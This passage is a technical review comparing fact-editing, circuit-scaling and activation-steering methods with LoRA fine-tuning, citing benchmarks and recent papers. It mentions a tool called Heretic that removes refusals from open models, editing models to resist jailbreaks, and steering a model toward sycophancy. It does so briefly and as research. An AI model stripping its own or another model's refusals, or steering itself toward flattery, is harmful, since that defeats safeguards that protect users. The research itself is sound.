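*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined how editing studies had trained their fine-tuning baselines. It found that the usual code trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never returned, which the paper calls depth-first training. Ordinary, breadth-first training goes through the whole set of facts many times, and each update averages the gradients from a small batch.

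To separate these two differences, they first changed only the order of training, still updating on one fact at a time. The table shows success rates on Llama-3-8B for facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that gives more rank to the matrices that seem to matter most. Capability is the average score on general tests such as arithmetic and translation, and it was about 57 before editing.

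| Method and order | Success | Success on paraphrases | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, depth-first | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3 |
| One layer, breadth-first | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA, depth-first | 3.8% | 3.3% | 44.8 |
| AdaLoRA, breadth-first | 90.5% | 69.7% | 49.9 |

AdaLoRA looks useless for editing when it is trained depth-first. To see why, Yang and colleagues split 1,000 facts into five groups and followed each group through training. Under depth-first training, the model learned each group well but lost it as later groups overwrote it, whereas all five groups improved together under breadth-first training. RoseLoRA, another variant of LoRA, was a weak baseline for a different reason. It restricts the trainable weights so heavily that it learned almost nothing in either order.

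The second experiment increased the batch size, which greatly reduced the damage to general capability from tuning one layer and helped AdaLoRA a little. Larger batches also somewhat lowered success on paraphrases, especially for AdaLoRA.

Yang and colleagues next looked for the best place to tune. In Llama-3-8B they tried five choices of weights in each of 32 layers, for a total of 160 training runs. The model could learn the facts at almost every location. Tuning early layers gave the best results on paraphrases, while tuning later layers or single MLP matrices did less damage to general capability. They prioritised capability and chose the second MLP matrix in layer 22 for Llama, all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and the second MLP matrix in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their method, LocFT-BF, is still localised, but they found the location by testing the options rather than by causal tracing.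 It trains the chosen weights directly, without LoRA.

After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, scored on free generation, the results on zsRE were as follows:

| Method | Success | Success on paraphrases | Capability | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.31 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, by an average of 33.7 percentage points over the next-best method. It also handled 100,000 zsRE facts with a success rate close to 100% and little loss of general capability, though its results on paraphrases declined. Models edited with two other recent methods in the same test lost capability sharply after 20,000 facts. In a separate test with 1,000 facts, LocFT-BF also worked on Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion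 parameters. Trying every layer of the largest model would have taken too much compute, so Yang and colleagues picked the layer at the same relative depth as in the 7-billion-parameter model. This gave a success rate of 99.3%, compared with 98.6% when they reused layer 6.

The older editors still won some comparisons. On CounterFact paraphrases, MEMIT beat LocFT-BF by 48.5% to 33.2% on Llama and by 40.9% to 11.8% on Qwen. These prompts put irrelevant text in front of the original statement. MEMIT optimises each edit with random text in front, which prepares the edited model for such prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest adding similar text to the fine-tuning data.

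Two larger reservations are that breadth-first training can return to every fact many times, which an editor working through a sequence can't do, and that MEMIT had done well with 10,000 facts in a single batch. Yang and colleagues reply that real corrections rarely arrive strictly one by one. That is reasonable for a developer who updates a model every month, but less so for one who must fix an error today.

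The LocFT-BF evaluation also replaced the test of neighbouring facts with general benchmarks. A model could keep its scores in arithmetic and translation and still wrongly place half of Seattle's landmarks in Paris after an edit. Damage to neighbouring facts was the main criticism of fine-tuning in 2022, and the new training order can't fix this for single edits, because with only one fact the two orders are the same. The LocFT-BF results strongly support fine-tuning for changing thousands of facts, but ROME may well still have its original advantage on a single fact.

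### How LoRA itself compares

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared MEMIT directly with a rank-8 LoRA. They inserted 16 facts at a time into GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and also tried simply stating the new facts in the prompt. They scored the same edits in several ways. These are some of the accuracies for GPT-J:

| Dataset and scoring | MEMIT | LoRA | Facts in the prompt | No edit |
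|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, free generation | 0.629 | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.066 |
| CounterFact, new answer against old | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.614 |
| CounterFact, free generation | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.200 |
| MQuAKE, free generation | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.198 | 0.050 |
| RippleEdits, free generation | 0.475 | 0.537 | 0.478 | 0.543 |

MQuAKE and RippleEdits test whether the model also updates what follows from a new fact. For example, if the British prime minister changes, the model's answer about who the prime minister is married to should change too. Neither method handled this well, and on RippleEdits the unedited model scored highest.

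Across both models and all scoring methods, LoRA beat MEMIT in 9 of 18 comparisons, 6 of them on GPT-J. Which method wins can depend on the scoring. On CounterFact, MEMIT leads by 0.178 when the test compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, but LoRA leads by 0.356 to 0.312 when the test checks whether each token of the right answer is the model's top prediction.

LoRA loses most clearly on that comparison of probabilities. The unedited model already scores 0.614 on it, so the test presumably includes many facts that should stay the same, and LoRA may be changing some of them. This would fit the earlier finding about fine-tuning and neighbouring facts, but we can't confirm it from the combined score. Pohl and colleagues chose LoRA's settings for batches of 16, and found that these settings lowered its accuracy at other batch sizes and on general language tasks.

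The experiments on training order point to a similar weakness. On CounterFact, breadth-first AdaLoRA learned 96.3% of the facts on Llama-3-8B, but the model's general capability score fell to 39.3, compared with 54.1 after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit. The result was reversed on Mistral and Qwen, where AlphaEdit reduced capability to about 15 and 17, while AdaLoRA left it at 39.6 and 53.2. The comparison is only rough because the figures come from separate experiments and AdaLoRA was updating on one fact at a time.

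Some newer editors reportedly beat LoRA variants. *LOKI* (2026), which builds on the same idea as AlphaEdit, had a higher average score than its competitors, including AdaLoRA, at every scale up to 1,000 zsRE edits. But such a ranking means little unless the training order is known, because changing the order alone raised AdaLoRA from 3.8% to 90.5%.

The methods also differ in how much of the model they can change. In the Llama-3-8B set-up of *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), ROME edits layer 5, MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8, and AdaLoRA has adapters in every layer. This may help explain AdaLoRA's high success rate under breadth-first training and the wider damage it sometimes does.

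### Do edits survive later fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after correcting it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the corrections, using more than 200 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They edited facts from zsRE and CounterFact, mainly with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and then trained the models on other material, mostly 170,000 commonsense questions. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately. They edited five models but did not fine-tune the DeepSeek model, because the editors worked so badly on it.

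The table gives success rates for 1,000 zsRE edits.

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
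| Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

Most edits to GPT-J survived fine-tuning. On Llama-2, AlphaEdit lost nearly half of its success rate after LoRA and most of it after full fine-tuning. AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit protects old facts by writing new ones in directions that the model hardly uses, which later training can easily disturb. They did not test this explanation directly.

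Editing changed the models' activations slightly, mostly from the edited layers onwards, whereas fine-tuning changed them more, throughout the network and in directions nearly unrelated to those of the edits. Even when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the unedited layers of Llama-2, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact fell from about 100% to 60%.

Edits were more likely to survive fine-tuning when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano". Losing an edit didn't always restore the original fact. One edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

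This fragility makes the editors less suitable for lasting corrections, but it doesn't show that LoRA would be better. Cheng and colleagues used LoRA only for the later training and did not test whether facts inserted with LoRA would survive a second round of fine-tuning.

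## Can strengthening the parts that perform a task make a model better at it?

Making a model better at a whole skill, such as arithmetic, is a bigger change than editing a fact, which replaces one answer with another. A simple approach based on interpretability is to find the components that perform the skill and strengthen them. But the most striking gains so far have come from weakening something that interfered with the skill. Comparisons with LoRA are scarce, and the one for a method called Steer2Edit trained LoRA on little data.

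### How circuit scaling works

Once a researcher has picked out the attention heads that matter for a task, circuit scaling gives each head's output its own factor s:

x_mid = x + s₁ · head₁(x) + s₂ · head₂(x) + …

Multiplying an attention head's output by 1 leaves it unchanged, by 0 removes it, and by 2 doubles it. Scaling the head's weights can have the same effect, because each head adds to the residual stream through an output matrix, and doubling that matrix doubles what the head adds. MLP neurons can be scaled the same way.

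Scaling can only amplify what a component already computes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a circuit for addition raises the right answer's score by 2 relative to a competing wrong answer, while the rest of the model lowers it by 3. The total is −1, so the model gets the sum wrong. Doubling the circuit's output gives 4 − 3 = 1, and the model gets it right. But if the circuit has done the sum incorrectly and contributes −1 itself, doubling it only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. In real models, the effects don't add this simply, because later layers react to the change. Scaling should therefore help most when the circuit already computes the right answer but the rest of the model outweighs it.

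A more selective version scales only one direction of a component's output. If W is the matrix through which the component writes, and u is a vector of length 1, then

W' = (I + c uuᵀ)W

multiplies the part of the output along u by 1 + c and leaves the rest alone. Setting c to 1 doubles that part, −1 deletes it, and anything below −1 reverses it.

ThinkEdit uses this kind of edit on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and sometimes write too little. Vauban's research brief *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reasoning in LLMs* describes the steps. The researchers took two groups of a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems, those with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning and those with fewer than 100. The difference between the two groups' average activations at each layer gave a direction for reasoning length. The researchers picked the 4% of attention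 heads whose output pushed most strongly towards short reasoning, and deleted that part of the heads' output (c = −1).

The edit changed 0.2% of the model's parameters and raised accuracy on cases with short reasoning by 6.39% compared with the unedited model, not with LoRA. The gain came from weakening the heads that cut reasoning short, although the aim was to strengthen reasoning.

### Steer2Edit

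Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, extended this approach to every attention head and MLP neuron in a model. They start with a difference-in-means vector v for each layer's attention output and another for its MLP output. Each component then gets a score g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output. The score is positive if the component tends to push the model towards the desired behaviour, and negative if it tends to push the other way. The size of the edit is

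λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − τ, 0) / κ

where τ is a threshold and κ controls the overall strength. With τ = 0.1 and κ = 0.4, a component scoring 0.3 gets λ = 0.5, one scoring −0.2 gets λ = −0.25, and one scoring 0.05 is left alone. A positive λ amplifies what the component writes along v, and a negative λ reduces it. The method uses no gradient descent, though Sun and colleagues did choose the threshold and strength by trying several settings and measuring the model's behaviour.

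They tested three goals: refusing harmful requests disguised by "jailbreak" attacks, preferring true answers to false ones, and reasoning more briefly. The table gives results for the first two goals, including those for AlphaEdit, a fact-editing method that Sun and colleagues adapted. Accuracy on other tasks is an average over maths, programming and commonsense questions.

| Goal and model | Edit | Success on the goal | Accuracy on other tasks |
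|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing attacks, Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| | AlphaEdit | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| | Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| | AlphaEdit | 39.9% | 66.3% |
| | Steer2Edit | 53.1% | 62.7% |

The paper's headline results compare Steer2Edit with activation steering. At the same accuracy on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning. The safety gain doesn't seem to come from refusing everything. When Steer2Edit and ordinary steering both wrongly refused about 66% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, Steer2Edit refused about 28 percentage points more of the attacks.

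An appendix does include rank-1 LoRA, applied to the attention and MLP matrices, but it had almost no effect on any of the three goals. Sun and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's limited capacity. Full fine-tuning had more effect, but it often made models refuse harmless requests too.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with Wang and Veitch's experiment, where a rank-1 LoRA worked very well for truthfulness. The training data may matter more. Wang and Veitch trained on both truthful and untruthful answers. Sun and colleagues gave LoRA only the positive examples, while Steer2Edit also had the negative ones because it needs both to compute v. The examples also came from the models' own responses, and a model learns little from imitating what it already writes. A LoRA trained on the same contrast as Steer2Edit would be a much better test.

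In several models, Steer2Edit improved truthfulness largely by weakening heads that pushed towards false answers, since the values of λ were mostly negative. None of its three goals required the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from looping

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported a much larger gain in mathematics in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at maths without using gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

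Qwen3.5-0.8B has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before answering, but it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers in this mode reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra was told that looping was a possible problem, but not how to fix it. It could inspect the weights with Python and run the model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of problems or texts. The work took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back, according to *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026).

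*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) works through this familiar method using Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing some productive reasoning with a version of the same reasoning that went in circles. It ran them through Qwen and computed the difference-in-means vector, looping minus productive, at one layer. The loop direction, u, is this vector scaled to length 1.

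Astra then edited the second MLP matrix in layers 15 and 19. In this model, the matrix has 3,584 columns, one for each neuron, and each column is a vector of 1,024 numbers. If neuron j has activation h_j and column w_j, the MLP adds this to the residual stream:

Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

The dot product u · w_j measures how far column j points along the loop direction. The edit subtracts a multiple of that part:

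w_j' = w_j − α(u · w_j)u

For example, suppose a column writes 0.5 along u when its neuron's activation is 1. With α = 1, the edited column writes nothing along u. With α = 6, it writes 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so a neuron that used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away five times as strongly.

Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
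|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The random direction barely helped, which is good evidence that u is related to looping. The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along u on looping text, for a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

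| Model, thinking on | MATH-500 | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | IFEval (following instructions) | MATH-500 answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

It is unclear how reliably Astra could repeat this. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Takehi and colleagues made only one attempt for each budget of runs. Astra's edit brought the MATH-500 score to 12.3% with 10 runs of the model and 14.1% with 25. On IFEval, the 25-run edit scored lower than the 10-run edit (39.9% against 49.0%).

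### A steering vector stored in the weights

Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as an example of a new way to program neural networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argue that it is activation steering. The algebra supports them. Every edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector u, so the change to the whole matrix is uvᵀ, where v_j is −α(u · w_j) for an edited column and 0 for the others. The new output is

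(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v · h)u

This adds the steering vector u to the residual stream with strength v · h. Ordinary steering uses the same strength at every token, but here the strength depends on the neurons' activations, so it is large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

Astra set v with a simple rule. Wang and colleagues at UC San Diego kept the same fixed direction, which came from interpretability, but replaced the rule with a trained "sensing vector" that sets how hard to push along it. This improved the edit further. They also found that the short texts Astra had written gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real attempts at problems.

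Barry improved on that rule without training the model. Astra had found u in 15 minutes but spent about eight hours deciding which columns to change and by how much. Barry noticed that this choice is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with linear constraints. Barry labelled tokens from Qwen's own output as looping or productive and looked for the v that would

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₃₅₈₄|

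subject to v · h ≤ −δ at looping tokens

and |v · h| ≤ ε at productive tokens.

The constraints require a push of at least δ away from looping where the model is stuck, and a push of at most ε in either direction where it is reasoning normally. No v satisfies every constraint, so the program allows violations but penalises them. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so it also determines which columns are used. Barry kept the eight columns with the largest effect in each layer and solved for their values again. Each solution took about a minute.

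| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own output | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The linear program did about as well as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights. The method in the last row needed no texts from Astra, only a simple repetition detector and another difference-in-means calculation, but it still depended on Astra to choose the layers. Its slightly lower maths scores fit Wang and colleagues' finding that Astra's texts gave the better direction.

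In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) likens the edit to the method in Heretic, a tool that removes refusals from open models, and thinks a competent human researcher would have done the same. Goedecke also argues that normal training remains the best way to update a model's weights, which is plausible but only an opinion. The comparisons in the table are with the unedited model and other edits, not with LoRA, and Wang and colleagues' summary likewise compares their trained version with Astra's edit. Franzen notes that Takehi and colleagues had not established any advantage over conventional training in speed, cost or effectiveness.

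The missing LoRA experiment would be easy to set up. Like a ROME edit, the change uvᵀ has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update, with u as B and vᵀ as A. LoRA on the same two matrices would have 2 × (1,024 + 3,584) = 9,216 trainable numbers and could represent Astra's edit exactly. Wang and colleagues' sensing vector amounts to training A while keeping B fixed. Training both A and B, perhaps on Qwen's own solutions that reached an answer, would show whether gradient descent finds something better than the loop direction. It might not with only eight short texts, which were all Astra needed to find u.

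### Removing an obstacle and adding an ability

Much of the excitement was about a small model getting six times better at maths. But Qwen can already solve many of these problems when it doesn't loop, and turning thinking mode off is a simpler way to stop the looping.

That is Qwen's default setting for this model. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026) describes a test in which a GitHub user ran the unedited model this way, with the same token limit. It scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how one counts the answers. Jonathan Coletti separately tested both models in both modes:

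| MATH-500 score | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited | 50.2% | 43.6% |

With thinking off, the edit lowered the score by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3). If the edit had made Qwen better at maths in general, it should have helped in this mode too. The edited model with thinking on scored 4.4 points higher than the unedited model with thinking off. This may be the ordinary benefit of longer reasoning, which the loops had been hiding. In the main experiment, a third of the edited model's answers still hit the length limit, so a more complete fix might show a larger benefit.

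Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit let the model "finish answers it could already work out". They defend their choice of setting by arguing that turning thinking off raises the score without repairing the weights. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether Astra can diagnose a fault, but the higher score matters more to anyone choosing between methods, because changing a setting takes less work than either an edit or a LoRA. Maier similarly complains that the experiment did not compare the edit with easier ways of stopping loops, such as changing how each token is chosen.

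Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra a model that rarely loops, Google's small Gemma 3 270M. Only 8.5% of its answers reached the token limit. Astra's edits raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, a gain that Astra reported as "not established". The researchers concluded that an edit could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but couldn't add an ability that the model lacked.

The contrast between the two models fits that conclusion, but the Gemma result is weak evidence for the general rule. Gemma has only 270 million parameters, and LoRA might not have taught it much competition maths either. Without a LoRA run on the same model, we can't tell whether the method or the model limited the result.

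Other attempts to add an ability have also failed. In a May 2026 study of the larger Gemma-3-4B-IT, researchers took a task vector, which is meant to carry a skill, and kept only the part that lay along SAE directions. This brought no meaningful gain in mathematics. It also discarded about 97% of the vector's squared length, leaving it about a sixth as long as the original, so the result may be stronger evidence that those SAE directions captured the skill badly than that a vector can't carry it.

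AlexWortega (2026), in *Qwen3.5-4B Capability Vector v1*, tried adding a "capability direction" computed by contrasting two models. The activations were perfectly separable, but adding the direction produced no statistically significant improvement over about 80 runs on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. One developer's first attempt is weak evidence on its own.

The distinction between an obstacle and an ability isn't always sharp. In the made-up addition example, doubling the circuit would make the model better at sums by any ordinary measure, even though the model was already computing the right answer. Fine-tuning can also work by bringing out abilities that a model already has. But a loop direction contains no information about how to solve an equation, while gradient descent can teach a model something new if the examples contain it, because the loss penalises every wrong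 prediction, whether or not the model already has a component that could correct it.

### Writing an ability from scratch

Takehi and colleagues did get Astra to add abilities to much smaller networks. In one experiment, a network trained by reinforcement learning had to back up a simulated car before jumping a ramp. It had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra read the network's weights and changed 3.5% of them in a single edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts.

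Astra also wrote entire networks for three simplified video games without running them first. Maier gives their average scores beside those of networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method:

| Game | Written by Astra | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

In 9×9 Go, a network that Astra wrote without test runs won 26–43% of its games against a PPO network of the same size. A network it wrote with 50 test runs won 70–79%.

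These results show that an ability can be written directly into a network's weights when a person or model knows a procedure for the task. Astra's Breakout network calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Maier describes this as turning a hand-designed algorithm into weights, and notes that ordinary code running the same algorithm would have been the obvious baseline. The results aren't a comparison with LoRA, because PPO was training a network from scratch.

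The Qwen edit had a different basis. Honnibal (2026) emphasises in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra improved Qwen by writing Python programs and running the model, not just by looking at raw weights. Astra could identify a pattern that accompanied looping, but it had no procedure for solving competition maths that it could write into the network.

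## How far does activation steering fall short of LoRA?

Direct comparisons with LoRA are easier to find for activation steering than for circuit scaling. The best known is AxBench, which tests how well methods make a model bring up a chosen concept. LoRA scored about two and a half times as high on it as difference-in-means steering. Steering methods trained by gradient descent have since matched LoRA on that task, and some have beaten it. Vectors computed without training have mostly still scored well below LoRA, although they beat it in a test of truthfulness and in one where examples were scarce.

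### How AxBench works

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each method could make a model work a given concept into its answers, whatever the user asked. For example, if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a soup recipe, a good answer gives the recipe and mentions the bridge.

Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the labels of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They drew 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and half of them Gemma's responses to unrelated instructions. The examples cost less than a cent per concept to make.

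Difference-in-means and linear probes used both the positive and negative examples, while LoRA used only the positive ones. Prompting needed no examples. A language model read the description of the concept and wrote an instruction to mention that concept, which was placed before the user's request.

To test a method, Wu and colleagues had the altered model answer 10 everyday instructions per concept. A language model acting as judge then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

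overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. An answer with three 2s scores 2, and lowering one of them to 1 gives 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. Lowering it to 0 instead gives 0, whereas the ordinary average would be 1.33.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes some steered answers scored in the same way. When steered towards alcohol, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. When steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, Gemma wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer also scored 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but it scored 0 for the instruction and therefore 0 overall.

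Steering had one advantage over LoRA in this test. For every concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the ten instructions to pick the best, and scored the method on the other five. LoRA has no comparable setting to adjust after training, so each concept got a single LoRA. The choice of strength matters because stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. Choosing it also takes a lot of computation, as Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. Here it took 140 answers per concept. Bao and colleagues propose learning the strength and the direction together during training, which removes this step.

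### What AxBench found

The table gives the overall scores out of 2. LoReFT trains a low-rank change to activations end to end. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector at one layer.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
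| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

On average, LoRA scored 2.6 times as high as difference-in-means, 3.7 times as high as SAEs, and more than 6 times as high as linear probes. Probes scored this low even though they were among the best methods for detecting concepts. Prompting beat LoRA in all four settings, so someone who only wants a model to mention a topic, such as bridges, has little reason to use either LoRA or steering.

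ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means apply a steering vector in the same way and differ only in how they find it, yet ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high and came close to LoRA. So most of the gap between LoRA and difference-in-means on this benchmark can't be due to the form of the intervention.

However, training a vector does not guarantee that it will steer well. Wu and colleagues also trained a plain steering vector to raise the probability of the positive responses, and it averaged 0.026, the lowest score of all. They held their other supervised vectors to a length of 1 during training, but not this one, because they found it hard to steer with under that constraint.

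The exact size of LoRA's lead is uncertain. LoRA scored slightly lower on the larger model than on the smaller one, while prompting's score rose by about half. A larger model should be at least as easy to train to mention a concept, so LoRA may be able to score higher than it did here. The benchmark also suits prompting well, because Gemma's developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen think this can make prompting seem an unfair baseline.

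The judge is imperfect too. Wu and colleagues had five people score 30 steered answers each, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs. The people agreed with one another about equally well (0.57). Jørgensen and Hansen list some clear mistakes. In one, Gemma was steered with a feature labelled "spain" and answered a programming question with a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Such mistakes, if random, would add noise to every method's score, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.615 to 0.239 over hundreds of concepts.

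### Choosing better SAE features

SAEs did so badly on AxBench partly because of how researchers had labelled the features. An automated system labels each feature by describing what the texts that activate it have in common, but a feature that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, developed a quick test for features that do affect the output. They first read off the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote if the model turned it straight into a prediction. They then ran the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly, and checked whether any of those tokens had become likely. The measure is

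P = (1 − r/V) · p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The feature's output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without it.

Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores were mostly in the later layers, while those in the early layers mostly tracked the input. One feature at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and promoted words for hair. Steering with it on the opening "She saw" made the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. A feature at layer 8 responded reliably to the word "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and stronger steering made the model repeat "school".

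Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

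The selected features scored about three times as high as the SAEs in the original study and came close to LoRA, but selection accounts for only part of the improvement. Even without selection, Arad and colleagues' features scored much higher than those of Wu and colleagues, presumably because the two groups applied the features differently. Selection itself raised Arad and colleagues' scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

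Selecting features also changes which concepts are tested, because each AxBench concept comes with its own feature and discarding a weak feature discards the concept. LoRA's score covers all 500 concepts, including those for which the SAE had no effective feature. The result shows that a quick check can identify SAE features that steer well, but a developer who needs one of the discarded concepts still has to find another method.

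Jørgensen and Hansen gave the features new labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For every feature, they measured how much of each post activated it and how well this predicted the post's tags. They removed rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum and steered Gemma-2-9B towards the matching tags.

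With these labels, SAE steering performed about as well as AxBench's LoRA on several forums. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that their method still fell short of prompting, despite claiming in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They also didn't run LoRA on the new labels. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that topics like "baseball" are easier to write about than AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might well have improved too.

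Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature and write that AxBench used one strength for all of them. This appears to be a misunderstanding, since Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength independently for every concept.

Their method did not transfer to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well using a public set of SAEs. They regard steering with SAE features as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for checking what a feature represents than for running a product.

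### Copying what a prompt does

If prompting works so much better than steering, one could try to find out what a prompt does to a model's activations and reproduce it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this by running a model twice on the same response, once with an instruction such as "be sycophantic" in the prompt and once without it. At each token, the effect of the instruction on the activation h is

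Δ = h(with instruction) − h(without instruction)

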